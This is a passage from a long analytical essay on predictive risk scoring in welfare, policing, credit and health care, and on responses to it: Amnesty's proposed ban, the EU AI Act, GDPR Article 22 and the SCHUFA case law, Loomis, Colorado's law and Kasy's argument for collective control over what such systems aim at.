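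Narayanan credits the fairness movement with a few successes. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias, and British police changed a tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. But he finds that more often the problem was a broken institution or the lack of any way to appeal, and he calls fairness fixes "a bandage for a bandage". He is less sure whether these fixes delay deeper reform or merely fail to bring it about, since this is hard to test.

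Some supporters of scores rely on audits to expose discrimination. An audit can reveal a bad proxy or an unequal error rate, but it does not settle whether the institution should be making that kind of decision about people at all.

### What better engineering could fix

Several of the seven flaws have at least partial remedies. A county can retrain a model on its own cases, run a trial to measure its programme's effects, and replace a complicated model with a short formula that a defendant can check. It can also hire staff to hear appeals and drop questions that invite dishonest answers.

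Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that the remedies take away what made the system attractive. Developers sell these tools as accurate, fair and efficient. A trial may take years, because a lender has to wait to see who repays. Appeals need staff, which reduces the promised savings. A model fitted to one county's cases can't be used as is in the next county. Two of the flaws would remain even with these remedies, since some events in people's lives are unpredictable and groups do differ in their recorded outcomes.

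That is a strong argument against the way vendors market these systems, but it is weaker against an agency that never expected to save money and is willing to pay for the trial, the appeals and the retraining. The researchers would probably say that such an agency has met its burden, or has built a system their definition doesn't cover.

Wang and colleagues also dispute the other side's best example, hip and knee replacement, which Kleinberg and colleagues presented as a problem that needs only prediction. They argue that the model assumes everyone with the same risk of death would gain equally from surgery, and that it doesn't allow for patients who would choose surgery despite the risk. For every futile operation avoided, nearly four patients who would have lived through the year have their surgery postponed. But Wang and colleagues say their objection is weaker if hospitals use the model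 only to reconsider the riskiest 1% of patients.

At present, campaigners and academics have to show that each new system causes harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof should fall instead on the developer and the agency that deploys the system. They would have to answer 27 questions about the seven flaws satisfactorily before going ahead.

The bar would vary:

- It is higher for governments than for private firms.
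- It rises when people have no alternative. A rejected job applicant can try another employer, but a defendant can't choose another court.
- It rises with the severity of the consequences. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs little justification for sending them an advertisement.
- It is higher for burdens, such as detention, than for opportunities, such as a university place.

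The paper doesn't settle who would judge the answers. This matters a great deal because a regulator that accepted every vendor's accuracy figures would change little, while one that demanded proof on all seven points might approve nothing.

### Amnesty's proposed ban

Amnesty International defines risk profiling as assessing how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. It proposes banning the practice in policing and criminal justice, social security and migration. The ban would apply to simple rules as well as machine learning, even when an official makes the final decision. Governments would also have to prohibit the development and sale of these systems, and agencies would have to stop using them even before new laws pass.

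The report draws on 133 peer-reviewed publications and a decade of earlier investigations, and makes three main arguments. The first is that agencies have no reliable record of who committed fraud, so they train models on cases that often include honest mistakes. The second is that a risk profile treats someone as a suspect because of what similar people did. If investigators then concentrate on those people, they find more violations among them and feed the results into the next model. Third, Amnesty International argues that human review comes too late, because selecting someone for investigation is already unequal treatment.

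Automated checks as such would remain legal. If a claimant reports one income and the employer reports another, an agency can follow up, because the discrepancy concerns that person's own claim. Credit card companies similarly compare each customer's spending with that customer's past spending. Welfare agencies, however, tend to compare a household with other households, so an "anomaly" may just be an unusual family.

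Amnesty International's report overstates parts of its scientific argument. It describes attempts to predict crime or benefit fraud by individuals as debunked and calls human behaviour inherently indeterminable, but reviews of the research have repeatedly found that structured tools predict offending better than unstructured judgment. Most of Amnesty's case doesn't depend on prediction being impossible, because modestly accurate predictions can still lead to a great many false accusations.

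### The Swedish benefits system

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, had used machine learning since at least 2013 to score benefit applicants for risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, asked the agency for information in October 2021, and it refused. Over the next three years the reporters sent dozens of requests, nearly all without success, and went to court twice. Applicants under investigation did not know that an algorithm had flagged them.

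The reporters, working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, eventually obtained an unpublished dataset on thousands of applicants for temporary parental benefit. According to Amnesty International, which supported the investigation, the system disproportionately flagged women, low earners, people without degrees, and people who were born abroad or whose parents were. Unequal flagging alone doesn't prove that a system makes more mistakes about one group, but Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* reports that the system also flagged marginalised groups incorrectly.

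In February 2025 a minister told parliament that he assumed the agency was applying the law correctly (Riksdagen, 2025). The data protection authority, IMY, opened a case in June. Its letter asking the agency for information, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons.

The case ended on 18 November 2025 without a ruling on whether the system was lawful. IMY (2025) saw no reason to investigate further because the agency had taken the risk profile out of use and had no current plans to bring it back. The campaigners got the system switched off, but without a precedent that would bind another agency, or this one if its plans change.

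The case also shows the burden of proof that Wang and colleagues complain about. Outsiders spent three years getting the data needed to show a problem. Under a presumption of illegitimacy, the agency would have had to produce its own evidence before scoring any applicants.

### What EU law already bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits some uses of AI. Two of its bans concern scoring.

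The first ban is on social scoring by public bodies or private firms. It covers systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time" based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment" that either occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Ordinary credit scoring based on relevant financial data therefore remains legal.

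The second ban is on assessing or predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

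The word "solely" narrows the crime ban considerably. A tool that weighs other facts along with the profile is "high-risk" under the Act, so it is regulated but not banned. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on Article 5, which don't bind the courts, say these other facts must be real and meaningful, so that a developer can't escape the ban by adding a token input. They also say that predictions about places generally fall outside the ban. As an example of prohibited social scoring, they describe a welfare agency that estimates fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality. An agency may still check claims using relevant data that it collected lawfully.

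The three proposals differ in scope.

| | Wang and colleagues | Amnesty International | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Illegitimate until justified | Ban | Ban |
| Where | Any field | Policing, social security, migration | Social scoring in any field; crime prediction |
| Simple rules without machine learning | Not covered | Covered | Generally not covered |
| Predictions about places | Not covered | Covered in policing | Generally not covered |

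Most of the tools discussed so far would fall outside both bans. Amnesty International's ban clearly covers only one of the four tools in the first section's table, COMPAS, because the others are used in child welfare, health care and private lending, which are outside the ban's three fields.

Neither of the EU's bans has a well-known enforcement case. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, which are the main users of fraud and crime scores. In Sweden, the minister's answer of February 2025 refers to an inquiry that had yet to propose a system for supervising compliance. IMY handled the benefits case under data protection law, so the case provides no guidance on Article 5.

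### Human error and scores that bring help

Supporters of scores reply that without them officials will fall back on their own judgment, which is often worse and harder to audit.

Wang and colleagues answer that human judgment isn't the only alternative to predictive scoring. An institution can publish priority categories, as American states did when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Older people got priority because age strongly predicts death from the disease, and health workers got it partly in recognition of the risks they had taken. People could understand the order and argue about it. Where nobody can predict success well, as with research grants, a lottery among qualified applicants may be more honest. Wang and colleagues accept using prediction to draw the categories, and they note that simple formulas are often about as accurate as machine learning. Their dispute with the supporters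 of formulas is therefore narrower than it looks. They object mainly to choosing a rule for its accuracy alone.

Amnesty International says the same objections apply when a police officer profiles people without a computer, so it isn't defending official discretion either. To address benefit fraud, it proposes simpler procedures, better help for claimants, well-designed random checks, and investigations based on individual evidence.

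Random checks can find less fraud than checks guided by a score. Suppose 2% of claims are fraudulent, but a score can pick out a group in which 6% are. A thousand random checks would find about 20 frauds, while a thousand guided by the score would find about 60. The other 940 people investigated using the score would be honest, and they may come mostly from a few poor neighbourhoods. Amnesty International holds that a higher detection rate can't justify treating those people as suspects. Someone who thinks it sometimes can will reject the ban, even if they accept every point about bias in the data.

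The harder objection is that a ban would also remove scores used to direct help to people. Since 2007, Spanish police have used VioGén, a 35-item questionnaire, to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence will be attacked again. The proposed ban covers police systems that predict reoffending, so as worded, it would include VioGén. Amnesty International lists the system among its examples of harm. It cites a leaked document on 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attackers. Of these women, 14 had received a low or non-specific risk score.

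Those deaths are a serious indictment, but they don't show whether the police would have protected more women without the score. The count also leaves out women whose high scores brought protection that worked. VioGén is far from reliable but better than chance. Its measured accuracy lies between 0.65 and 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Wang and colleagues ask for less justification when a system hands out opportunities than when it imposes burdens. But when Chile developed a system to identify children at risk, the digital rights group Derechos Digitales warned that families who hadn't asked for help might find the contact invasive. A low score can also leave someone who needs protection without it, so an institution that scores people in order to help them still has to show that it correctly identifies those who need help.

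Amnesty International's alternatives were meant for detecting fraud. A police force can't protect threatened women by random selection, and if it waits for individual evidence of a second attack, the attack may already have happened. The police could instead use published categories, for example by giving priority to women whose attackers have breached a restraining order, but someone would have to test whether that protects more women than the questionnaire does.

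## The case for a human decision and a right to challenge the score

Some people would let the police keep a tool like VioGén for advice, but think a human must decide what happens to each person scored, and that the person must be able to learn the reasons and dispute them. Unlike Amnesty International, they think an institution can start from a prediction and still treat people fairly, provided it gives them reasons and listens to their objections. European law already contains much of what they want, though courts disagree about when it applies.

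### Why institutions owe people reasons

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's book on fairness and machine learning, argues that scoring software should be compared with an organisation's whole decision procedure, not with one official. This answers a common defence of the software, that a judge's or loan officer's mind is opaque too. One official rarely decides alone who gets a loan, a job or a university place. An organisation decides, using written rules, files and appeals, and it has these procedures because individual officials are inconsistent and hard to read. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". Software that replaces part of the procedure has to provide the same protection.

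A human decision and a right to challenge the score are meant to protect people from arbitrary decisions. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman distinguish two kinds. In the first, officials apply no fixed rule, so two people with the same record can get different answers depending on who opens the file. In the second, officials apply a fixed rule that has no good reason behind it. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is consistent, but the choice is still arbitrary.

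Software is good at reducing inconsistency in decisions, and it can also help avoid decisions made for bad reasons. Barocas and colleagues accept that a predictive model uses a fact only because it predicts something, and many rules written by committees can't meet even that standard. But the fact that something predicts an outcome is a good reason to use it only if the institution ought to care about that outcome.

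Predictions also rely on how similar people behaved. Suppose an insurer charges drivers of red sports cars more because those cars have more accidents. A skilled driver may object that the price has nothing to do with her. A model with more facts about her would reduce the problem, but the insurer would still be judging her by a group.

A model also can't use a fact it has no field for. In one American system that allocated home care, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. A human decision-maker who knew about the amputation could have disregarded the answer. An applicant can tell a loan officer that a debt in her file is a mistake, but an online form may have nowhere to say so.

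The argument supports several demands that don't always go together:

- **Reasons.** The institution explains what led to the result.
- **A challenge.** The person can correct the facts, add missing ones and get a new decision.
- **A human decision.** Someone with the authority to do otherwise makes the decision.

People can get reasons without a human decision, as with a published points table, and a human decision doesn't guarantee reasons, since an admissions panel can decide without giving any. A challenge usually does need a human, because someone has to recognise that a fact outside the table matters. The case for a human is therefore stronger on appeal than in a routine first decision. People who favour formulas could accept this, since their evidence is about how accurate predictions are, not how complaints are handled. But people who don't know about the score won't appeal, which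 is a problem if a human is involved only on appeal.

Governments usually owe people more justification for their decisions than firms do. In the United States, public agencies often need a rational basis for their rules, partly because people can't take their case to a competing agency. Private companies have no matching legal duty, but Barocas and colleagues think companies still owe some justification when the decision is important enough, even if the person could apply elsewhere.

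### The Loomis compromise

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered these demands in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk, and mentioned the scores when ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five years of supervision.

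Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate, because the developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret. He also said a score based on other people's behaviour denied him an individual sentence. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts used to calculate the score, since they came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

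But the court limited how judges can use COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must warn in writing that the method is secret, that it relies on group data, that no validation study has been done for Wisconsin, and that research has questioned whether the tool rates too many minority defendants as high-risk.

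Under this compromise, a human still makes the decision, but the defendant loses much of the right to reasons. Loomis could correct a wrong answer on the form, but he couldn't find out whether that answer had mattered. A judge who reads the warnings learns to be cautious, but not how much to discount the score. And a judge who cites the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record may still have given a harsher sentence because of the score, perhaps without realising it.

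### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". The regulation covers lenders, employers, insurers and most public agencies. A separate directive covers police and criminal courts.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the article for the first time in a case about credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. It identified three conditions, all of which have to hold:

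- **There is a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court reads it broadly. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
- **The decision rests solely on automated processing.** This includes profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. Most risk scores fit this definition.
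- **The effect is serious.** The decision has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them.

The court treats the article as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, face further limits.

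An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The court expects national laws that authorise automated decisions to provide at least the same rights. Where an exception applies, the GDPR therefore lets software make the first decision, and a human intervenes on request. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

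The word "solely" seemed to let a credit agency easily avoid the rule by saying that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

### Why the court treated the score as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms. It wouldn't say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

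In 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who took no action against SCHUFA. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The remaining question was how the score affected the applicant, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases".

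The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but a bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. By treating the score as a decision, the court gave her a right to an explanation from SCHUFA, which had the information.

This also means that a score can fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal, depending on how strongly the bank relied on the score. The scoring agency then needs one of the article's exceptions, which are hard for it to use because it normally has no contract with the people it scores. The Wiesbaden court had expressed serious doubts about whether a German statute on scoring provided a valid legal basis, and the CJEU left that question for it to decide. Two years later, the Wiesbaden court still hadn't given its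 final judgment, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*.

Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that the same score could count as a decision when one bank uses it as a cut-off but not when another weighs it with other facts. The agency is supposed to inform people before it processes their data, but it may not know then how its customers will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. American law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the score is for.

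### What claimants had to prove

German courts soon disagreed about how much proof "draws strongly" requires. The table follows PayTechLaw for the earlier rulings and Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* for the last one.

| Court | Date | View of the score's influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court | May 2024 | An abstract risk that it is decisive is enough | Ban on calculating and passing on the score automatically |
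| Munich Higher Regional Court | February 2025 | The claimant must prove it for a specific decision | Claim failed |
| Bamberg Regional Court | March 2025 | Inferred from the score's commercial use and letters from banks | Ban on solely automated scoring of the claimant; €1,000 in damages |
| Bayreuth Regional Court | April 2025 | Presumed, unless SCHUFA shows otherwise | €3,000 in damages for several violations |
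| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court | June 2025 | The claimant must prove it for a specific decision | Claim failed |
| Federal Court of Justice | October 2026 | Presumed if a refusal followed soon after the score | Cases sent back to Dresden |

SCHUFA said it would appeal the three rulings against it. The higher courts' argument was reasonable, since banking and consumer law requires lenders to look at income, assets and other facts as well. But their approach put a heavy burden on claimants, because a rejected applicant can't see the bank's rules and the bank has little reason to reveal them.

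The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, tried to solve this problem on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Clemens Pfitzer, 2026) describes the table that one of them received, which listed every value SCHUFA had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. His base score was 20.22%. For enquiries by the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation.

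Part of that spread could come from the kinds of contract involved. SCHUFA adjusts its base score for the customer's industry and the type of transaction, according to LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the Bayreuth judgment in the table. The claimant would not have learned this from the letter.

The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to reveal more, including how it weighted the most important criteria. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that order because Dresden hadn't established whether the scores had affected any contract. There is no general right to this explanation. But a claimant now only needs to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The law then presumes that the score was decisive. SCHUFA can try to rebut this presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, an article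 on a German advice site.

SCHUFA got the Dresden judgments overturned, but consumers gained a much easier test than the higher regional courts had applied. The rule may soon matter less in Germany. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) described a law due to take effect on 20 November that would require SCHUFA to explain its calculations even to people who had suffered no disadvantage.

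### Two Austrian rulings

In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority applied the SCHUFA judgment to the credit agency KSV1870. A consumer had applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen.

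The authority banned KSV1870 from using the complainant's data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless the complainant consented. KSV1870 had no contract with the complainant, no statute authorised the scoring, and the complainant hadn't agreed to it. The supplier that automatically rejected the complainant could rely on the contract exception, so it could go on automating its decisions. It received only a reprimand for failing to inform the complainant properly. This outcome follows from the text of Article 22, but it does little to put a human in charge of the refusal.

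A second Austrian case shows why it is important to identify a specific decision. In April 2019, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score. He asked the credit agency for information in April 2021, and the data protection authority partly upheld his complaint in January 2022. A lower court agreed with the authority in November 2025, finding that a bad score could lead a seller to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice.

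Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling in June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). It held that a possible effect wasn't enough, and that the lower court should have established whether there was a concrete decision about this man and how it affected him. More than five years after his request, he still had no final answer on whether he was entitled to an explanation.

### What the company must explain

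In February 2025, the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal was even harder to understand without an explanation.

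The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it. One suitable method is to tell the person how the result would have changed if their data had been different.

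Suppose a lender requires a 90% estimated probability of repayment and an applicant has 87%. The agency might tell her that she would have 91% without one missed payment on her record, and 88% with two more years at the same address. She then knows to check whether the missed payment is hers, because removing it would get her over the threshold, while correcting her address history wouldn't. A list of the model's 200 coefficients would contain the same information in a form she couldn't use.

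This kind of explanation shows what a missed payment does to the score, but not why it should count so heavily or whether 90% is a sensible threshold. Those questions concern the objective and the policy, which an individual complaint rarely changes. The agency may also not know the lender's threshold, in which case neither company can give the whole explanation alone.

A company can't refuse the request just by claiming a trade secret. The CJEU requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which must weigh the interests on both sides. National law can't impose a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Loomis would have been much better off under this procedure, because a judge could at least have examined how COMPAS used his answers.

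Regulators have begun to enforce the duty to explain. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving customers standard phrases instead of explaining why software had rejected their credit card applications. The Federal Court of Justice also found fault with SCHUFA's 2023 letters, which consisted of tables and a reference to more information online. According to Berliner Zeitung, those letters were an insufficient explanation if the claimants prove the rest of their case. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score it describes as easier to understand, and it plans to retire the old ones by the end of 2028.

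### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The GDPR mostly gives rights to the scored person after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers and deployers before and during use. The Act classifies a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits, and some uses by police and courts.

A developer can avoid this classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment that a human will make. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so a system that predicts whether someone will repay a loan or do well in a job always counts as high-risk. Its developer can't avoid the duties by arguing that the score is only preparation, and the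 CJEU rejected much the same argument in the SCHUFA case.

These are the main duties that bear on human decisions:

- **Design for oversight (Article 14).** The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.
- **Use (Article 26).** The deployer must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them.
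- **Impact assessment (Article 27).** Before first use, most public deployers, and private firms that provide public services, must describe who will be affected, the likely harms, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. Lenders that score individuals must do this too, as must life and health insurers that use AI to assess risk or set prices. Most private employers don't have to.
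- **Explanation (Article 86).** A person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help, so the person affected doesn't have to prove that software alone was responsible. But it provides only an explanation. To get a new decision, the person would need Article 22 or an ordinary appeal. Article 14 requires that a human be able to intervene, but it doesn't normally require a human to approve each result, so one supervisor could be watching thousands of automatic decisions.

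The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed them until 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification of systems, so it is of little practical use before then. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with examples of what is and isn't high-risk. Examples would help with borderline cases such as a European version of the AFST, because the list doesn't mention child protection by name.

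The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. The new text would have presented automated decisions as something organisations may use under certain conditions, instead of something people have a right to avoid. It would also have clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal was in a separate bill from the regulation that delayed the AI Act, so that regulation left Article 22 unchanged. The Austrian and German rulings of 2026 both apply the existing text.

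### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado takes a similar approach to the human decision but imposes fewer duties in advance. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments. The state postponed that law, then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027.

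The new law drops those general duties and focuses on individuals' rights. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology and explain unfavourable decisions, and people can correct wrong data and seek human review. The law covers scores and recommendations that "materially influence" an important decision, so a deployer can't avoid it just by having an employee make the final choice.

This trade may be acceptable to people who care most about getting reasons for a decision and being able to challenge it, but it is a poor one for anyone worried about harms that individuals can't see. A rejected applicant can find a wrong entry in her own file, but she can't tell from it that the system makes more mistakes about women than about men. The impact assessments in the 2024 law were meant to find such patterns.

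### How much influence makes a score a decision

All these rules need a way to tell when a score matters enough, and they put the line in different places.

| Rule | Influence that counts | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | The score may not determine the sentence | A sentence supported by other stated factors |
| GDPR, after the SCHUFA judgment | The user "draws strongly" on the score | A prohibition unless an exception applies; an explanation; in most cases, human review |
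| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer decides on the basis of the system's output | An explanation of the system's role and the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The output "materially influences" the decision | An explanation, correction of data and human review |

"Influence" can itself mean more than one thing. The Wiesbaden court looked at how often a low score led to refusal. A different measure is how often the score changed the decision. With D₀ and D₁ again standing for the decisions without and with the score, the two measures are

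P(D₁ = refuse | low score)

P(D₁ ≠ D₀ | low score)

Suppose two banks each receive 100 applications from people with low scores, and each refuses 95 of them. Bank 1 would have refused 70 of those 95 even without the score because their incomes were too low, so the score changed 25 decisions. Bank 2 hardly looks at income and would have refused only 10 of the 95, so the score changed 85. Both banks refuse people with low scores "in almost all cases", but the score matters far more at Bank 2.

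Only the bank, not the applicant or the agency, can calculate the second figure, by running its rules again without the score. The German presumption is a practical answer because it spares the applicant from proving something she has no way to know. It will sometimes give an explanation to someone the bank would have refused even without the score, but that is a small drawback compared with leaving the others without one.

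The calculation is harder if a human makes the final decision. An official who follows 95% of a system's recommendations may be deferring to it or may simply agree with it. A rule based only on the rate of agreement can't distinguish the two, and it gives deployers a reason to arrange a few overrides. PayTechLaw advises companies that want to stay outside Article 22 to show that they assessed the whole case and that the score played only a supporting role. This advice could lead companies to actually assess each case, or only to improve their paperwork.

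The AFST is a middle case, since supervisors regularly override its defaults. A court might well find that the county doesn't draw strongly enough on the score to meet the SCHUFA test. The phrase "materially influence" fits the tool much better, because a default can change many decisions even if staff can reject it.

### When the system recommends a series of steps

The definitions become harder to apply when software plans several steps toward a goal. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that helps a welfare agency get claimants into work recommends weekly appointments for one man. He misses the third because he is ill, so the agent recommends asking for a medical certificate within five days. He sends the certificate late. The agent recommends cutting his benefit, and an official checks the file, confirms both failures and approves the cut.

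The official made a human decision for reasons she can state, and the facts in the file are correct. But if the agent had recommended monthly appointments, as it did for other claimants, there might have been nothing to punish. That initial choice mattered most, but its effect on the man at the time was probably too small to count as "similarly significant".

His lawyer could cite the SCHUFA judgment, in which the CJEU refused to exempt a score from Article 22 as a preparatory act. The lawyer would argue that the agency drew strongly on the earlier recommendations when it created the record that led to the cut. But the Austrian Supreme Administrative Court requires a concrete decision with a demonstrable effect, and a court might accept only the cut itself as such a decision. The AI Act and the Colorado law fit somewhat better because neither requires a solely automated decision. Even so,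 an explanation of the cut might cover only the missed appointment and the late certificate. To understand what happened, the man would also need to know why the agent chose weekly appointments and what else it considered.

A system can also harm people by failing to recommend them for help. Patients don't apply for the care programme, so those whom ImpactPro scores too low don't get a refusal letter. Under the German rule, they would have no unfavourable decision to connect with the score, and under the other laws they might not know there was anything to ask about. A right to challenge decisions could help these patients only if the deployer had to record whom the system passed over and tell them.

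## The case for letting the people affected set the goal

A successful challenge corrects one person's score but seldom changes what the score is for. A borrower can get a wrong debt deleted from her file, but the credit agency will go on predicting the same thing about everyone else. Some people therefore think that those affected by a system should help choose its goal, and the measurable objective that stands in for it, before anyone builds a model.

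### Kasy's argument

The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy made this case at length in his 2025 book *The Means of Prediction*. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, restates it as a policy brief. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system maximises a measurable objective. It takes in data and chooses whichever action it expects to do best on that objective.
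2. People want different things, so the chosen actions leave some of them better off and others worse off.
3. The main conflict over AI is therefore between people, and it is about who picks the objective.
4. In practice, whoever controls the inputs picks it. The inputs are data, computing power, expertise and energy, which Kasy calls the means of prediction.

He concludes that the people affected need a share of control over the objective, and that they won't get it without some control over the inputs.

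Kasy thinks critics of AI spend too much time on its errors. One of his examples is software that rejects job applicants who seem likely to join a union. If it could predict this perfectly, its false-positive rate would be zero for every racial group, so it would pass the test that COMPAS failed, but most people who object to it would still object. Kasy (2024) argues more generally in *The Political Economy of AI* that common tests of fairness take the decision-maker's objective for granted. If outcomes are perfectly predictable, a policy that maximises profit passes those tests however unequal the result.

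He goes too far when he says that AI applications are typically controversial because of their objective and not because they fail at it. The Dutch fraud system wrongly accused thousands of parents, which is a failure even for anyone who wanted to catch fraud. But the union example shows that removing the errors wouldn't end the controversy.

### Why control over one's own data isn't enough

Kasy reads the GDPR as giving people something like property rights over their data, and he thinks these rights protect them less than they seem to. Suppose a health insurer wants to predict a disease from facts that anyone can see, such as age and occupation. It uses a simple formula:

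Ŷ = X × β

X is the list of facts about a person, Ŷ is the prediction, and β holds the weight on each fact. The insurer needs health records to estimate β, but it doesn't need to keep or reveal any particular record. Differentially private statistical methods add randomness so that nobody who sees the result can tell whether a given person's record was in the data. The insurer can use such a method and still get a reliable β.

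Each volunteer can then share a health record without risking their own privacy. Once the insurer has β, it can refuse cover to anyone who probably has the disease, including people who never shared anything. Economists call this a data externality, because one person's data affects what happens to others. An individual right to withhold or delete a record doesn't prevent it, so Kasy wants people to decide collectively what the insurer may use its predictions for.

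His work leaves open how much of this is specific to AI. Bank owners chose lending policies long before they had software, and those policies also helped some people and hurt others. AI differs partly because software needs a written objective, which people can debate and vote on much more easily than a loan officer's aims. The rest of the argument would apply equally to many powerful companies that use no AI.

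Scoring tools also differ from the large language models that take up much of Kasy's brief. Those models need enormous computing power, but he accepts that data is the tighter limit in many other fields. A county that scores families already holds most of the records, so it has more leverage over its developer than a user has over a technology company. The county is more likely to lack expertise than data. Allegheny County hired university researchers to build its model, and a panel of residents would also need someone to explain the options.

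### Lots, delegated votes and the workplace

Kasy wants people to have more of a say than a vote in a national election every four years. He proposes sortition, choosing decision-makers by lot, as courts choose jurors. A random but representative group of stakeholders would meet regularly, learn about a system, debate it and decide. He also suggests liquid democracy, in which people can vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to anyone they trust, who may pass it on.

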